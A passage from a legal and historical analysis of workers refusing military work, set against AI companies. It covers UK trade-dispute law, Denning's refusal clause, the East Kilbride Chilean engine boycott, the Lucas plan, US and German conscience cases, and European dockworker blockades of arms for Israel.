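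These unions had economic interests behind their politics. Staff who demand Denning's clause may have none, but their strike could still qualify as a trade dispute. If employees strike for the right not to work on a holy day, their reason is religious, but the dispute is still about working time. A union could argue that a demand not to work on weapons is likewise about terms of employment, even if the reason is conscience. The employer would cite *Mercury*, which allows a judge to consider the reason for a strike as well as the demand. The union's case would be much stronger if it had promised to end the strike once the company granted the clause, even if the military contract went ahead. Ludlow, in *Industrial Action the ongoing limitations on trade unions to call industrial action*, therefore advises unions to keep their members' other concerns out of the stated aims of a strike.

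### Terms for other employers' staff

A strike over other people's pay and conditions can also fall outside section 244. In 1998 University College London Hospitals, a public health trust, was negotiating with a private consortium that would build and run a new hospital. Many of the trust's staff would have to transfer to the consortium. Their union, UNISON, wanted the trust to include a guarantee in the deal that everyone working at the new hospital would keep equivalent terms. According to Old Square Chambers, a group of barristers, the union wanted it to last 30 years.

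The members voted overwhelmingly to strike, but the Court of Appeal upheld an injunction against them. O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law Report*, sets out the reasons of Lord Woolf, who presided. Part of the demand was on behalf of people who had never worked for the trust, and the definition of "worker" did not cover them. The trust's current employees were seeking security against a future employer that nobody had yet identified, so their part of the dispute was also unlikely to qualify as a trade dispute.

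The High Court judge had given another reason, which threatens application clauses more. He thought the dispute was about the terms of a contract between the trust and other companies, not about terms of employment. An application clause would require an AI company to put limits on use into its contracts with customers. If a union strikes for such a clause, the company can argue, as the hospital did, that the dispute is about commercial contracts.

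Westminster City Council made such an argument in 2001 and lost on appeal. It wanted to transfer an advice unit with 75 staff to a private company, and UNISON members voted on a strike against the transfer. A High Court judge thought the dispute was predominantly about public policy and granted an injunction against the strike. The Law Gazette reports that the Court of Appeal lifted the injunction because a transfer would have significant consequences for the employees and the dispute was mainly about their terms and conditions. Thompsons Solicitors' *RMT v London Underground Limited (Court of Appeal, 16 February 2001)*, a commentary by a firm that acts for unions, adds that the judges effectively accepted that workers can have a trade dispute over who their employer is.

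The staff in Westminster were resisting a change that would affect them directly. An engineer facing a move to a military project is in a similar position. The comparison is much harder to make for a colleague whose work would stay the same but who objects to the company having the military contract.

### The pupil whom teachers refused to teach

The most useful later case for a union that wants a refusal clause is *P v NASUWT*, a non-political dispute over teaching a disruptive pupil. The head teacher had permanently excluded the pupil, known as P, but the school's governors reinstated him. The teachers refused to have him in their classes, and the head instructed them to teach him. Their union, the NASUWT, held a ballot in which 26 members voted for industrial action and none against. Supply teachers taught P separately, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *P v NASUWT (Court of Appeal, 9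 May 2001)*. P sued the union to end the action.

Everyone agreed that the teachers' contracts required them to obey the head's reasonable instructions, but they disagreed about whether this instruction was reasonable. As Barnett (2003) summarises in *House of Lords*, P's lawyers therefore argued that the teachers were disputing how their terms applied to one boy, and that section 244 covered only disputes about the terms themselves.

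The House of Lords found this compelling as a literal reading but rejected it. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *P v NASUWT [2003] UKHL 8 (House of Lords)*, Lord Hoffmann held that terms and conditions include "a dispute about what the workers are obliged to do". Lord Bingham thought the dispute plainly concerned "the job the employees are employed to do". The union had accidentally left two members out of the ballot, but the judges held that it kept its protection despite this small mistake.

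Denning's clause may be unnecessary on this wording. If a dispute about teaching one pupil is about terms and conditions, a dispute about transmitting one football match or adapting one model for an army seems to be as well. The staff could dispute the instruction without proposing a new term, as long as they held a properly conducted ballot.

The teachers, though, objected to what the work would be like for them, and their complaint ended once somebody else taught the boy, whereas the BBC technicians would not have been satisfied if somebody else had sent the signal. *Mercury* therefore still matters, and a union that objects on moral grounds is safest if it asks only for its members to be left out of the work, as the teachers wanted.

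The pupil sued, rather than the school. In the sixth-form college case, the minister went to court although the colleges had not opposed the strike. A tolerant employer therefore does not fully protect workers, because an outsider may ask a court to stop a refusal that the employer was willing to accept.

### Secondary action and sister companies

Section 224 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* withdraws protection from secondary action. Under this section, an employer does not become a party to another firm's dispute by trading with it or by belonging to the same group. If several employers are in dispute with their workers, each dispute counts as separate.

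British law used to be more permissive. In the 1970s port workers could lawfully help the ITF by refusing to assist a ship whose owner had no connection with their own employer, as the House of Lords confirmed in 1979. Parliament restricted secondary action the next year. Tug crews in Liverpool later refused, at the ITF's request, to move the *Hoegh Apapa*, and the Lords held this unlawful, as Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Merkur Island Shipping v. Laughton and ors. (The Hoegh Apapa)* reported in 1983.

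*Dimbleby v NUJ* (1984) showed how strictly judges treat companies as separate from one another. The National Union of Journalists had a long dispute with T. Bailey Forman, a newspaper publisher in Nottingham. Dimbleby & Sons, which published local newspapers around London, arranged for TBF, a sister company of the Nottingham publisher, to print them. The union told its members at Dimbleby not to supply copy for TBF to print.

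At the time, the law still protected some action against firms that traded directly with the employer in dispute. The union argued that TBF and the Nottingham publisher were effectively one business. The House of Lords held that the two were separate companies and that the dispute was with only one of them, so the union lost its protection.

This could be a serious obstacle for staff at a subsidiary. Suppose a British company employs the researchers and its American parent signs the military contracts. Researchers who demand a refusal clause are in dispute with their own employer over something it controls. But if they demand that the parent drop a customer, their dispute is with a company that does not employ them, and section 244 does not cover it. Staff of a different subsidiary who struck in support would be taking secondary action.

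The National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers (RMT) challenged the ban at the European Court of Human Rights. A group of its members had transferred from the engineering firm Jarvis to a smaller company, Hydrex, which later proposed to cut their pay. The union had only 17 members left at Hydrex, too few to put much pressure on the company, and it could not lawfully call out its much larger membership at Jarvis to support them.

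In *RMT v United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Convention's right to freedom of association covers secondary action, and that the UK's ban interfered with that right. It found no violation, however, because it regarded secondary action as less central to a union's work than primary action and gave Parliament wide discretion over economic and social policy. The union had an unusually sympathetic case, since the action concerned its own members' pay. A union that wanted secondary action over a foreign war would probably do no better.

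McAlpine and Cabrelli note that some academics think the ruling endorses the right to strike. That might encourage a British judge to interpret the definition of a trade dispute generously in a borderline case, but the definition would still apply.

### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made strikes easier to organise but did not expand the reasons for which unions may call them. Unions must now give an employer ten days' notice of industrial action instead of fourteen, and a successful ballot allows action for twelve months instead of six. The Act also repealed a 2023 law that let employers in some public services require a minimum level of service during a strike.

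In *Secretary of State for Business and Trade v Mercer* (2024), a UK Supreme Court case, Lady Simler noted that British law did not expressly protect people from punishments short of dismissal for joining a lawful strike. The 2025 Act provides for this protection but leaves ministers to specify which kinds of punishment it covers. It also removed the time limit, normally twelve weeks, on strikers' special protection from dismissal.

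Sections 244 and 224 kept their wording, according to the official text of section 244 in January 2026, after the Act had passed, and of section 224 in July 2026. *Unions call for legalisation of secondary industrial action*, from the doctors' union, the BMA, describes a proposed amendment to legalise secondary action. The amendment's supporters argued that contractors and agencies often employ people whose real dispute is with a decision-maker they share. Section 224 still prevents those workers from striking in support of one another.

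The new rights also depend on the old definition in section 244, so a union now gains more by keeping its demand within it. Engineers who strike for a refusal clause after a valid ballot would have a good claim to the improved protection. If they strike to make the company drop a customer, they probably would not, and the employer could seek an injunction before the strike began.

### The same wording in Britain and America

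Denning's clause resembles the hot cargo clauses that Congress banned in 1959. Carpenters in Los Angeles had a term that they "shall not be required" to handle non-union material, and Denning proposed that technicians be "not bound" to take part in certain broadcasts. Neither promise stops the employer from using other people for the work, but Congress treated the American one as a disguised boycott.

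American and British courts judge the wording differently because their rules protect different people. Section 8(e) protects the boycotted firm, so an American court must ask whom the clause is aimed at and whether it serves the employees' own interests at work. The British definition separates employment disputes from all others, so a court asks whether the disagreement is mainly about the strikers' jobs. A promise about what the strikers can be ordered to do is good evidence that the dispute is about their jobs.

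Britain does have a narrower rule against some boycott terms. The 1992 Act voids terms in supply contracts that require the supplier to recognise a union or use only union labour. It would apply to a builder's contract to buy only union-made doors, but not to clauses about armies, weapons or apartheid.

Denning's wording therefore helps a British union show that it has a trade dispute, although the union normally cannot enforce the promise it wins unless the agreement says that the promise is legally binding. In the United States, the same wording could make the agreement unlawful, at least where it singles out one firm's business. An AI company with staff in both countries could therefore face a lawful strike in Britain over a clause that it would be illegal for the company to sign in the United States.

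## Arms workers who refused, from East Kilbride to the German conscience case

In 1974, engineers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, stopped servicing jet engines for Chile's air force. No contract clause entitled them to refuse, but their refusal lasted about four years. Other arms workers tried to negotiate over what their company made, or refused individually and went to court over the consequences. Their success depended less on how strongly they objected than on whether their employer could replace them or give them other work.

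### The Chilean engines at East Kilbride

On 11 September 1973 General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, in a coup in which the air force bombed the presidential palace. The air force relied on the Hawker Hunter, a British jet with a Rolls-Royce engine. According to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018), the factory in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, was by then the only one in the world that serviced those engines. A few days after the coup, Robert Somerville, a shop steward (a union representative elected by the workforce), proposed a motion condemning the junta, and a union meeting passed it.

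The motion had no practical effect until the following spring, when some of the engines arrived for overhaul. The plant's 3,000 members of the Amalgamated Union of Engineering Workers, led by the Communist Bob Fulton, "blacked" the engines, meaning that nobody would work on them. IAMAW's *Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*, an article from the machinists' union in Canada, says that four engines arrived in April 1974 and that an inspector learned from the paperwork who owned them. Tribune's *Hands Across the Sea* (2024) dates the refusal to six months after the coup, which would be March.

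The engineers were taking a legal risk. An employer could then dismiss people for taking industrial action as long as it did not single out some of them. When the engines arrived, the Industrial Relations Act 1971 was still in force, and the special court that applied it had already fined the engineers' union for defying it. The Trade Union and Labour Relations Act 1974 replaced that law in the autumn. Until 1982, the new Act made unions almost immune from being sued over industrial action, whatever the dispute was about, but it protected the organisers of a refusal only if they had a trade dispute. Rolls-Royce could therefore have sought an injunction against the shop stewards by name, as the BBC later did against Hearn, the general secretary of the technicians' union.

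The company would have had a good case, because the engineers, like the BBC's technicians, objected to the customer and had not asked for a term excusing them from the work. Its case would be stronger today because the definition of a trade dispute is now narrower.

Rolls-Royce does not seem to have gone to court, and a court order might not have helped it much. A judge could have told the stewards to withdraw their call, but British courts do not order individual employees to do their jobs. Dismissing the engineers would have left nobody trained to service the other customers' engines that filled the factory.

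The company and others put pressure on the workers instead. According to Workers' Liberty, a socialist group, managers, the Labour government and union officials together eventually forced the engineers to give up the boycott. The government also owned Rolls-Royce, which the state had taken over in 1971. Even after they gave up the boycott, according to the same account, the workers put the engines back together with loose bolts and left them outdoors without protection against corrosion.

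The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper, reports a different ending, in which the refusal continued for four years until the engines disappeared from the factory overnight in 1978. Both accounts could be true if the engineers reassembled the engines under pressure but never overhauled them. Either way, the engines still belonged to Chile. Workers who refuse to repair a customer's property have no right to keep it, and neither a refusal clause nor a customer clause would give them one.

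### How much the boycott hurt Chile's air force

The boycott is famous for its supposed military effect, but the evidence for that effect is much weaker than the evidence that the boycott happened. STUC, the federation of Scottish unions, repeats the claim that the boycott grounded half of Chile's air force, and Jacobin says "most" of it was grounded. Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) makes the claim in its title. All three sources are sympathetic to the workers. The claim became widely known through *Nae Pasaran*, a 2018 documentary by Felipe Bustos Sierra, the son of a Chilean exile.

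Since a Hunter has one engine, four missing engines would directly ground at most four aircraft. The effect could have been larger if the air force also ran out of serviceable engines because it could not send any more to Scotland. Showing this would require Chilean maintenance and flying records from the period, and evidence that the air force could not get spare parts or repairs elsewhere. The workers did not know for decades whether they had achieved anything.

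In March 2015 Chile's ambassador presented Fulton, Somerville and their colleague John Keenan with the Order of Bernardo O'Higgins, the country's highest honour for foreign civilians. The award shows how Chile's later, elected government regarded the refusal, but it is not evidence of how many jets the refusal kept grounded.

Other workers can learn most from the conditions that made the boycott possible. The engineers had skills that Rolls-Royce could not find elsewhere, and they gave up only a small part of the factory's work. A written customer clause would have added little during those four years, because British courts normally treated such clauses as unenforceable, as they do now. It might have mattered more in 1978, when the engines left, if the agreement had stated that it was legally binding.

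### The Lucas Aerospace plan

Refusing to work on one customer's engines did not affect the rest of the factory's work. But workers whose jobs depend on military orders have to ask what else they could make. The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, tried to answer that question in detail.

According to a history published by the Industrial Workers of the World union (IWW), management wanted to integrate 15 factories more closely, lay off at least a fifth of the workforce and move further into military markets, where profits were high. The stewards had formed a "combine committee" of representatives from different sites and unions. In November 1974 it met Tony Benn, the industry secretary, to discuss nationalising the company. The government did not intend to take over component makers, but the idea that the workers should write their own corporate plan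 came out of the meeting.

The stewards published their plan in January 1976. It proposed about 150 products that the staff could design or make with their existing skills, including kidney machines, heat pumps and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. MayDay Rooms, an archive with a collection of the campaign's papers, also mentions wind turbines and hybrid power packs. The stewards' argument was partly moral, since they wanted to make socially useful things, and partly commercial. They quoted the defence secretary, Roy Mason, who had told Parliament to expect much less military aerospace work, particularly in design.

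The plan did not ask Lucas to turn any customer away, so it was not an end-use clause. But it addressed the main weakness of an application clause, which takes work from the people who asked for the clause without replacing it. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee (1976) accepted that production methods outside the aerospace business would suit some of the products better, so some of the new jobs might have gone to other people.

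Management refused to negotiate over the plan or to treat the committee as a negotiating body, and said it would concentrate on its established aerospace business. Lucas dealt with its unions through existing channels, mostly site by site, and had no agreement with a committee that cut across those channels. At one point it tried to set up and negotiate with a rival committee. The national unions gave little help either, because the committee's stewards spoke for members of several unions and so competed with the unions' own officials.

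The stewards had no better luck with ministers. In May 1978, more than two years after the plan was published, an MP asked why the Department of Industry had "consistently refused" to meet the committee. The minister, Gerald Kaufman, replied that he had met some of its members when another MP brought them to see him, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. Ministers had also discussed the plan many times with "trade union representatives" of the workforce, according to a written reply in Hansard that July, but they did not tell Lucas to talk to its workers.

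### The right that the Lucas stewards lacked

No British law obliged Lucas to discuss its products with its staff. The Employment Protection Act 1975 had just given unions a procedure for seeking recognition, but only independent trade unions could use it, and the combine was a committee of stewards. Even a recognised union could use the procedure only to bargain over the employment matters that also defined a trade dispute. Those matters did not include what a company makes, and American employers need not bargain over that either.

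The Industry Act 1975 came closer to what the stewards wanted. It provided for voluntary "planning agreements", in which a company would settle its investment and production plans with the government after consulting the unions, but hardly any company signed one. In 1977 a government committee chaired by Lord Bullock recommended putting workers' representatives on the boards of large companies, which would have given them a vote on products, but Parliament never legislated for it.

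The stewards could more plausibly have called a strike. Because their plan was a response to redundancies, a strike in support of it would probably have counted as a trade dispute, an advantage over the engineers at East Kilbride, whose jobs were not at stake. But a strike could only have pressed Lucas to talk, and workers who already feared for their jobs would have lost pay for products that did not yet exist.

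Lucas never carried out the plan. Some of the stewards later helped set up a centre that developed alternative technologies. The plan became a model for campaigners who want to convert arms factories to other work.

### The foundry worker who would not make tank turrets

Eddie Thomas refused arms work on his own. He was a Jehovah's Witness who worked for the Blaw-Knox Foundry & Machinery Company in Indiana, in a foundry that made sheet steel for industry. After about a year the company closed the foundry and moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. He looked for a transfer and found that every remaining department made weapons directly. He asked to be laid off, but the company refused. He quit on 6 November 1975.

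Indiana denied Thomas unemployment benefit because he had left without "good cause" connected with his work. The state's supreme court agreed by three votes to two, calling his decision more a personal philosophical choice than a religious one. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the US Supreme Court reversed, with only Justice William Rehnquist dissenting. The First Amendment protects the free exercise of religion, and Chief Justice Warren Burger held that a state puts heavy pressure on believers if it withholds an important benefit because they did what their faith required. He found no evidence for Indiana's argument that paying such claims could lead to widespread unemployment and to employers questioning applicants about their religion.

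Much of the argument was about where Thomas drew the line. He was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank, but not to make the turret. Another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making turrets. The Indiana court had treated both facts as signs that Thomas's belief was unclear. Burger answered that judges should not call his line unreasonable as long as his conviction was honest.

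An engineer at an AI company may draw a similar line, and be willing to work on a general model that an army might buy but not to adapt it for choosing targets. The ruling suggests that a refusal clause could avoid arguments about such distinctions if it depended only on whether the employee sincerely objects, and not on whether the objection is consistent or shared by colleagues. An employer would probably prefer to list the projects that people may decline, since a sincerity test makes it hard to predict how many people will refuse.

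The ruling protected much less than a refusal clause would. Thomas won money from the state but did not get his job back. Blaw-Knox was not a party to the case, and the First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. Burger assumed that the company would have dismissed Thomas if he had turned up at the turret line and refused to work.

The protection also covers only beliefs "rooted in religion", which leaves out somebody who objects to a war on political or moral grounds. Rehnquist complained that the majority had not made this limit clear enough, because it had not said whether it rejected the Indiana court's finding that Thomas's choice was philosophical. He feared that people would soon quit for any personal reason and claim benefit. The majority opinion gives that fear little support, because it relied on the original hearing official's finding that Thomas had quit for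 religious reasons.

Another American law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, does apply to private employers. It requires them to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship, which the Supreme Court defined in 2023 as a substantial burden on the business. An employer with plenty of civilian work might therefore have to move a religious objector to it. Judging by the record, Blaw-Knox had no such work to offer.

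For most objectors, a refusal clause could add to American law by covering convictions that are not religious and by protecting their jobs as well as their unemployment benefits. It could not create civilian work at a company that has none, so objectors there would also need the employer to promise paid leave, retraining or severance pay.

### The doctors at Beecham-Wülfing

German law gives an individual objector more protection. Doctors in the research department of the pharmaceutical company Beecham-Wülfing refused to work on a drug intended to suppress vomiting because they believed it would help armies fight a nuclear war. The drug had an obvious use for patients having cancer treatment, but the company had also considered its value for soldiers with radiation sickness. The company dismissed the doctors.

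On 24 May 1989 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment cases, set out a test for such refusals. It had already dealt with a printer who objected to printing advertisements for books that he thought glorified war. The doctors' case was harder because the drug was harmless in itself and its military use lay in the future. The court did not decide whether the doctors' fear was justified, but sent the case back to a lower court to reconsider the dismissal under its test.

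Later judgments apply the same test. The employee must tell the employer about the conflict and show that it is concrete and serious. The court defines a decision of conscience as one that a person makes in terms of good and evil and experiences as so binding that acting against it would cause real moral distress. If the employee shows this, judges do not examine whether the belief is sensible, much as Burger refused to examine where Thomas drew his line.

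The judges then ask whether the employer's instruction was fair. German law lets an employer assign work within the terms of the contract, but the employer must weigh both sides' interests. The constitution protects the employee's conscience and the employer's freedom to run a business, and a court must give each as much effect as possible. According to the 1989 ruling, the court should consider how severely the instruction affects the employee's conscience, how likely the conflict is to recur, and that the employee accepted some limits on personal freedom by signing the contract.

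If the instruction was unfair, the refusal is not misconduct and the employer cannot dismiss the employee for it. But the employer can still dismiss the objector if it has no other useful work for them and could not arrange any without considerable difficulty. Lawyers treat this as a no-fault dismissal for reasons relating to the person, like one for long-term illness.

*Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), a later decision of the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), shows why it matters whether the employer can offer other work. A department store dismissed a Muslim shop assistant who refused to stack alcoholic drinks. The court held that he had not broken his contract, because the store had taken too little account of his faith when it moved him to the drinks section. He had suggested other departments where he could work, and the court sent the case back because the lower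 court had not properly established whether those moves were possible.

Employers often object that the employee should have foreseen the conflict. The court also held that this does not normally defeat the claim, because people's convictions change. The exception is an employee who signs the contract already knowing that their beliefs will prevent them from doing any of the work. A pacifist who joins a missile company and immediately refuses to work on missiles would probably lose, while someone who joined an AI laboratory before it had any military customers would have a much stronger case.

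### The Munich tram

In 2026 a court in Munich applied the 1989 test to a dispute about army advertising, and the objector lost. The city's transport operator had covered one tram in camouflage colours and a recruiting slogan for the German armed forces. In January 2025 three drivers told management that their consciences did not allow them to drive it. One had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993. When he found he was assigned to the tram on 30 May 2025, he called the control room, which arranged a swap at the end of the line. The operator later gave him a written reprimand.

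The two sides settled the dispute over the reprimand, but the operator asked the court to declare that the driver had to drive the tram in future. In *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), ArbG München accepted that his distress was genuine but ruled for the operator. The judges reasoned that armed service lies at the centre of a pacifist's conscience, and that an objection carries less weight the further the work is from that centre. They placed driving a tram with an army advertisement at the edge. The assignment had also come up only once in a year and three quarters, and the judges said they would have to assess regular assignments differently.

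The argument about the operator's burden is less convincing. The judges admitted that the operator could easily keep one driver off one tram. They considered the burden heavy because it would have to treat all of its roughly 5,000 employees equally, and others might object to other advertisements. Only two more drivers had done so. An employer can make the same prediction about almost any exception, so a court that accepts it without evidence leaves little of the right to refuse. The driver has appealed.

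An engineer told to write targeting software is much closer to the use of weapons than a tram driver is, and would do that work every day. Under the Munich court's reasoning, this gives the engineer's objection more weight. But the same reasoning weakens each refusal as more colleagues join, because it becomes harder for the employer to work around them. One objector in a team of fifty is easy to reassign, but if forty object, the company may have nobody to do the work, which would entitle it to dismiss them.

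A refusal clause could improve on the German position by settling these questions in advance. The employer might promise to offer other work or retraining, and to treat refusals as disruptive only if more than an agreed number of people refuse. German collective agreements bind employers by law and apply directly to the union's members, so a member could enforce such a promise in court. German unions may strike only for aims that a collective agreement can regulate. A rule about who has to do which work probably qualifies, but a ban on selling to an army is much more doubtful.

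### Unions that defend arms jobs

Other arms workers want their factories to sell more. In Britain, their unions have openly defended military production, which makes sense from their members' point of view. Shipyards and fighter plants often have only a few possible customers, so losing one order can close a production line.

The disagreement has divided the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong. In 2022 its annual congress narrowly backed a motion for higher defence spending from GMB, a general union with many members in shipbuilding. In 2025 delegates passed a "wages not weapons" motion from the University and College Union, which represents lecturers, and in September 2026 they passed a similar one. The 2026 motion called for a view of security based on decent work, public services, climate action and peace (Jarvis, 2026, *TUC votes to reiterate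 opposition to increased defence spending*).

Prospect, a union whose members include engineers and civilian staff at the Ministry of Defence, spoke against the motion both times. Its general secretary, Mike Clancy, told the 2026 congress that he recognised the crisis in education and other public services but that his defence members were public servants too. "Solidarity is a two-way street", he added (Prospect, 2026). The TUC's leader, Paul Nowak, looked for a position that both sides could accept. A week before the vote, he urged ministers to reject the "right-wing argument" that they had to choose between defence and public services (PoliticsHome, *TUC Head Urges Government To Reject Choice*, 2026).

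GMB has continued to press for defence work. At its conference in June 2026, the defence secretary, John Healey, promised to use national security exemptions to give more contracts to British firms. Morning Star's *Defence Secretary says he will ensure British contracts at GMB conference* (2026) reported that the government was then arguing over a £15 billion package, while defence officials wanted £28 billion over four years.

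Unite, which represents many workers in aircraft and missile factories, campaigned in 2025 for the government to buy British-built Typhoon fighters. During the war in Gaza, its leaders argued that a union can support Palestinian workers while refusing to back campaigns against its own members' workplaces. That position would allow a union to help an individual who declines a project, but it is hard to reconcile with a customer clause, which could close those workplaces.

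Opponents dispute the economics. Morning Star's *Labour's £15bn military splurge could cost 20,000 jobs, research finds* (2026) describes an analysis by the Transition Security Project, which estimated that the government's defence plan would cause a net loss of 10,000 jobs, or more than 20,000 on its higher estimate, because ministers were cutting other departments' investment to pay for it. Even if those figures are right, they are little comfort to a welder in a naval shipyard, because the jobs the money would otherwise support are in other industries and often in other towns.

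The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Alternative Defence Review* (2025) returns to the idea behind the Lucas plan. It calls for an end to arms exports to countries at war or abusing human rights, including Israel and the Gulf states, and for a "just transition" that would move defence workers and their towns to other industries. The rail union RMT helped pay for the review, and one member of the review's working group belongs to Unite but took part in a personal capacity.

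Each of these unions negotiates for its own members, so a TUC vote does not decide what it asks an employer for. If a union at a warship yard demanded an application clause against warships, it would be asking many of its members to vote for their own redundancy. A refusal clause is easier to ask for, since the yard keeps the order and colleagues keep their jobs. Those colleagues might still resent doing the work that others decline, and a union that represents both groups would have to settle that before it went to the employer.

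## European dockworkers and arms for Israel since 2023

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, dockworkers in Greece, Sweden, France and Italy acted against military cargo bound for Israel. They kept several consignments off particular ships or quays, but none of these actions seems to have led to a lasting agreement with a port or terminal operator. Dockworkers can refuse military work with much less risk to their jobs than the people who make the weapons, because a port that turns away a container of ammunition still has all its other cargo to move, while a shipyard that gives up warships may have to close.

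### The Swedish blockade

On 14 January 2025 the Swedish Dockworkers' Union gave notice of a six-day blockade of all military equipment travelling to or from Israel through Swedish ports. Its vice-chair, Erik Helgeson, later said that 68 per cent of members had voted for it, according to Flamman's *Sades upp från hamnen tar fallet till domstol*.

Ports of Sweden, the employers' association, objected that the union had a collective agreement and was therefore obliged not to strike. Swedish law forbids unions to take industrial action to change an agreement still in force. The courts assume that a collective agreement leaves the employer in sole charge of the business unless the parties expressly agreed otherwise. The employers argued that a ban on one country's cargo would change that unwritten term.

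The union asked the Labour Court (Arbetsdomstolen) for a provisional declaration that the blockade was lawful. The court refused in *Beslut nr 2/25* on 23 January 2025 because the union had to show that the effects on the ports would probably be slight, and neither side had explained what those effects would be.

The union postponed the start of the blockade to 4 February and presented evidence that the action would stop almost nothing. In 2023 Sweden had exported military equipment worth 17.6 million kronor to Israel, about a thousandth of its total military exports. The union thought that most of this trade went by air, since sights and drone parts are light and valuable. Dockworkers cannot see inside containers, and in months of research the union had not found a single shipment that the blockade would affect. If the union did find one, its members might set the shipment aside and handle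 everything else.

The employers replied that the threat alone had alarmed defence companies, and that the armed forces had also contacted them. They said secrecy prevented them from giving evidence about the cargo, so the union's account went largely unanswered. On 3 February, Arbetsdomstolen unanimously declared in *Beslut nr 3/25* (2025) that the agreement did not prevent the blockade. The order was provisional. It dealt only with the agreement, because the employers had suggested that crimes might occur during the blockade.

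The court applied its 1980 ruling on a week-long blockade of transport to and from Chile. Under that ruling, a union with an agreement may take political action only as a protest or demonstration. An action that cuts off trade with a country indefinitely is unlawful because it limits the employer's right to choose its business partners. The union's interest in expressing its political view takes priority if the action is short and has little effect.

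The same union had failed this test in 2022, when it planned to block Russian ships for about three and a half weeks. In *Beslut nr 33/22* (2022), Arbetsdomstolen held that this was too long to be a protest, taking into account that the union had recently run a similar blockade for about a month and a half. The court reasoned that customers would avoid ports that might be unable to serve them.

The rule gives a union the most freedom to use blockades that achieve little. While a collective agreement is in force, a union cannot use a blockade to impose the permanent limit that a customer clause would create. But the employer may accept such a limit, because an express agreement overrides its control over the business. Swedish collective agreements are legally binding, so a union could sue over a breach.

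The union is freer to press for new terms when it has no agreement in force. In May 2025 it was striking for a new agreement after Ports of Sweden had signed one with a rival, the Transport Workers' Union. The employers claimed that the strikes broke the no-strike obligation, but Arbetsdomstolen's *Beslut nr 35/25* (2025) rejected the claim because the union was not trying to displace its rival's agreement. No Swedish ruling seems to decide whether a union with no agreement in force may strike for a clause about customers.

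Even if the union won a clause on arms cargo, the rival agreement might weaken it. In *Swedish Dockworkers' Union v. Sweden*, decided on 3 December 2026, the European Court of Human Rights (2026) accepted the Swedish rule that an employer with two competing agreements need only apply the first where both cover the same point. The rest of the second agreement still applies, so the clause might survive if the first agreement does not mention arms cargo. The employer could argue, however, that the first agreement's unwritten term about control of the business already covers the subject.

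Sweden has no one-week limit on sympathy action. In November 2023 dockworkers there began refusing to unload Tesla cars to support mechanics who were on strike for a collective agreement. The dockworkers who blockaded arms could not rely on this rule, because both sides accepted that the blockade was a political action and did not support anyone else's strike. Britain gives sympathy action no legal protection.

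### The dismissal of Erik Helgeson

The court's order did not protect Helgeson, the blockade's main spokesman. *Sweden*, a summary by BHRRC, a centre that tracks companies' human rights records, reports that Gothenburg RoRo Terminal dismissed him on 4 February, the day the blockade began, and that the union called this retaliation. He had worked at the port for 20 years. *Swedish Dockworker Fired Over Blockade of Israeli Weapons* (Smythe, 2025) reports that the company treated him as a risk to national security. A few days earlier, Ports of Sweden had told the Labour Court that the union's efforts to map arms shipments were a security risk and possibly a crime.

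*Till försvar av Erik Helgeson* (2025), a leaflet by the Swedish socialist group Socialisterna, says that neither the police nor the Chancellor of Justice opened an investigation into the criminal accusation, and that the company then accused Helgeson of disloyalty and of breaking its code of conduct. The leaflet takes Helgeson's side, but Flamman also reports that the police complaint was dropped. The union sued for his reinstatement and 1.7 million kronor.

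No final ruling in that case had been reported by late November 2026. In December 2025, Arbetsdomstolen's *Dom nr 97/25* (2025) settled which time limits apply when a union claims that a dismissal violated freedom of association. That ruling was probably in Helgeson's case.

The union has lost a related dispute. After Helgeson's dismissal, another operator in the port, APM Terminals, refused to let him in to visit members there. On 18 November 2026 the Labour Court found that the company had done nothing wrong. According to Internationalen's *AD* (2026), the court did not base its decision on the security concerns the company had given for excluding him. Proletären's *Erik Helgeson efter nya domen* reports that the union must pay APM half a million kronor. Helgeson complained that the court had still not said when an employer may use security laws to keep union representatives out.

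Helgeson might have kept his job while the two sides argued if an agreement had required the employer to let a neutral person examine a security accusation before dismissing a union officer. A customer clause would not have given him that protection.

### Machine-gun parts at Fos-sur-Mer

French dockworkers stopped a shipment because journalists had told them what it contained. Disclose's *France to deliver equipment for machine guns in Israel* reported that the *Contship Era* would call at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, on 5 June 2025 to collect 19 pallets, weighing 14 tonnes, of parts for machine-gun ammunition. The French firm Eurolinks had made the parts for Israel Military Industries.

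Members of the CGT union found the pallets and set them aside. According to Al-Monitor's *French dock workers block shipment of military material for Israel* (2025), their leader, Christophe Claret, said that once dockworkers refuse to load a shipment, nobody else may load it. The dockworkers planned to load the ship's other containers as usual. Jesuthasan's *French Dockers Block Weapons to Israel* (2025) reports that they also blocked two containers of cannon parts from another French firm, Aubert & Duval.

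The journalists and the union independently described the same cargo, which is good evidence that the parts missed this ship. There seems to be no public record of where the pallets went afterwards.

The law gives such a refusal little protection. France's constitution gives each worker a right to strike, and a union cannot sign that right away in a collective agreement, so a Swedish-style no-strike obligation would not have bound the dockworkers. But French courts define a strike as a complete stoppage in support of demands about work. A worker who refuses one task but does the rest of the job is normally not on strike and can be disciplined. A purely political stoppage is also unprotected. The dockworkers at Fos had leverage mainly because the employer could not use anyone else.

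A refusal clause would therefore be more useful in France than one might expect given the country's strong right to strike. It would protect workers who refuse to handle particular cargo, which strike law does not, and the rest of the port could keep working.

### Ammunition and steel in Piraeus

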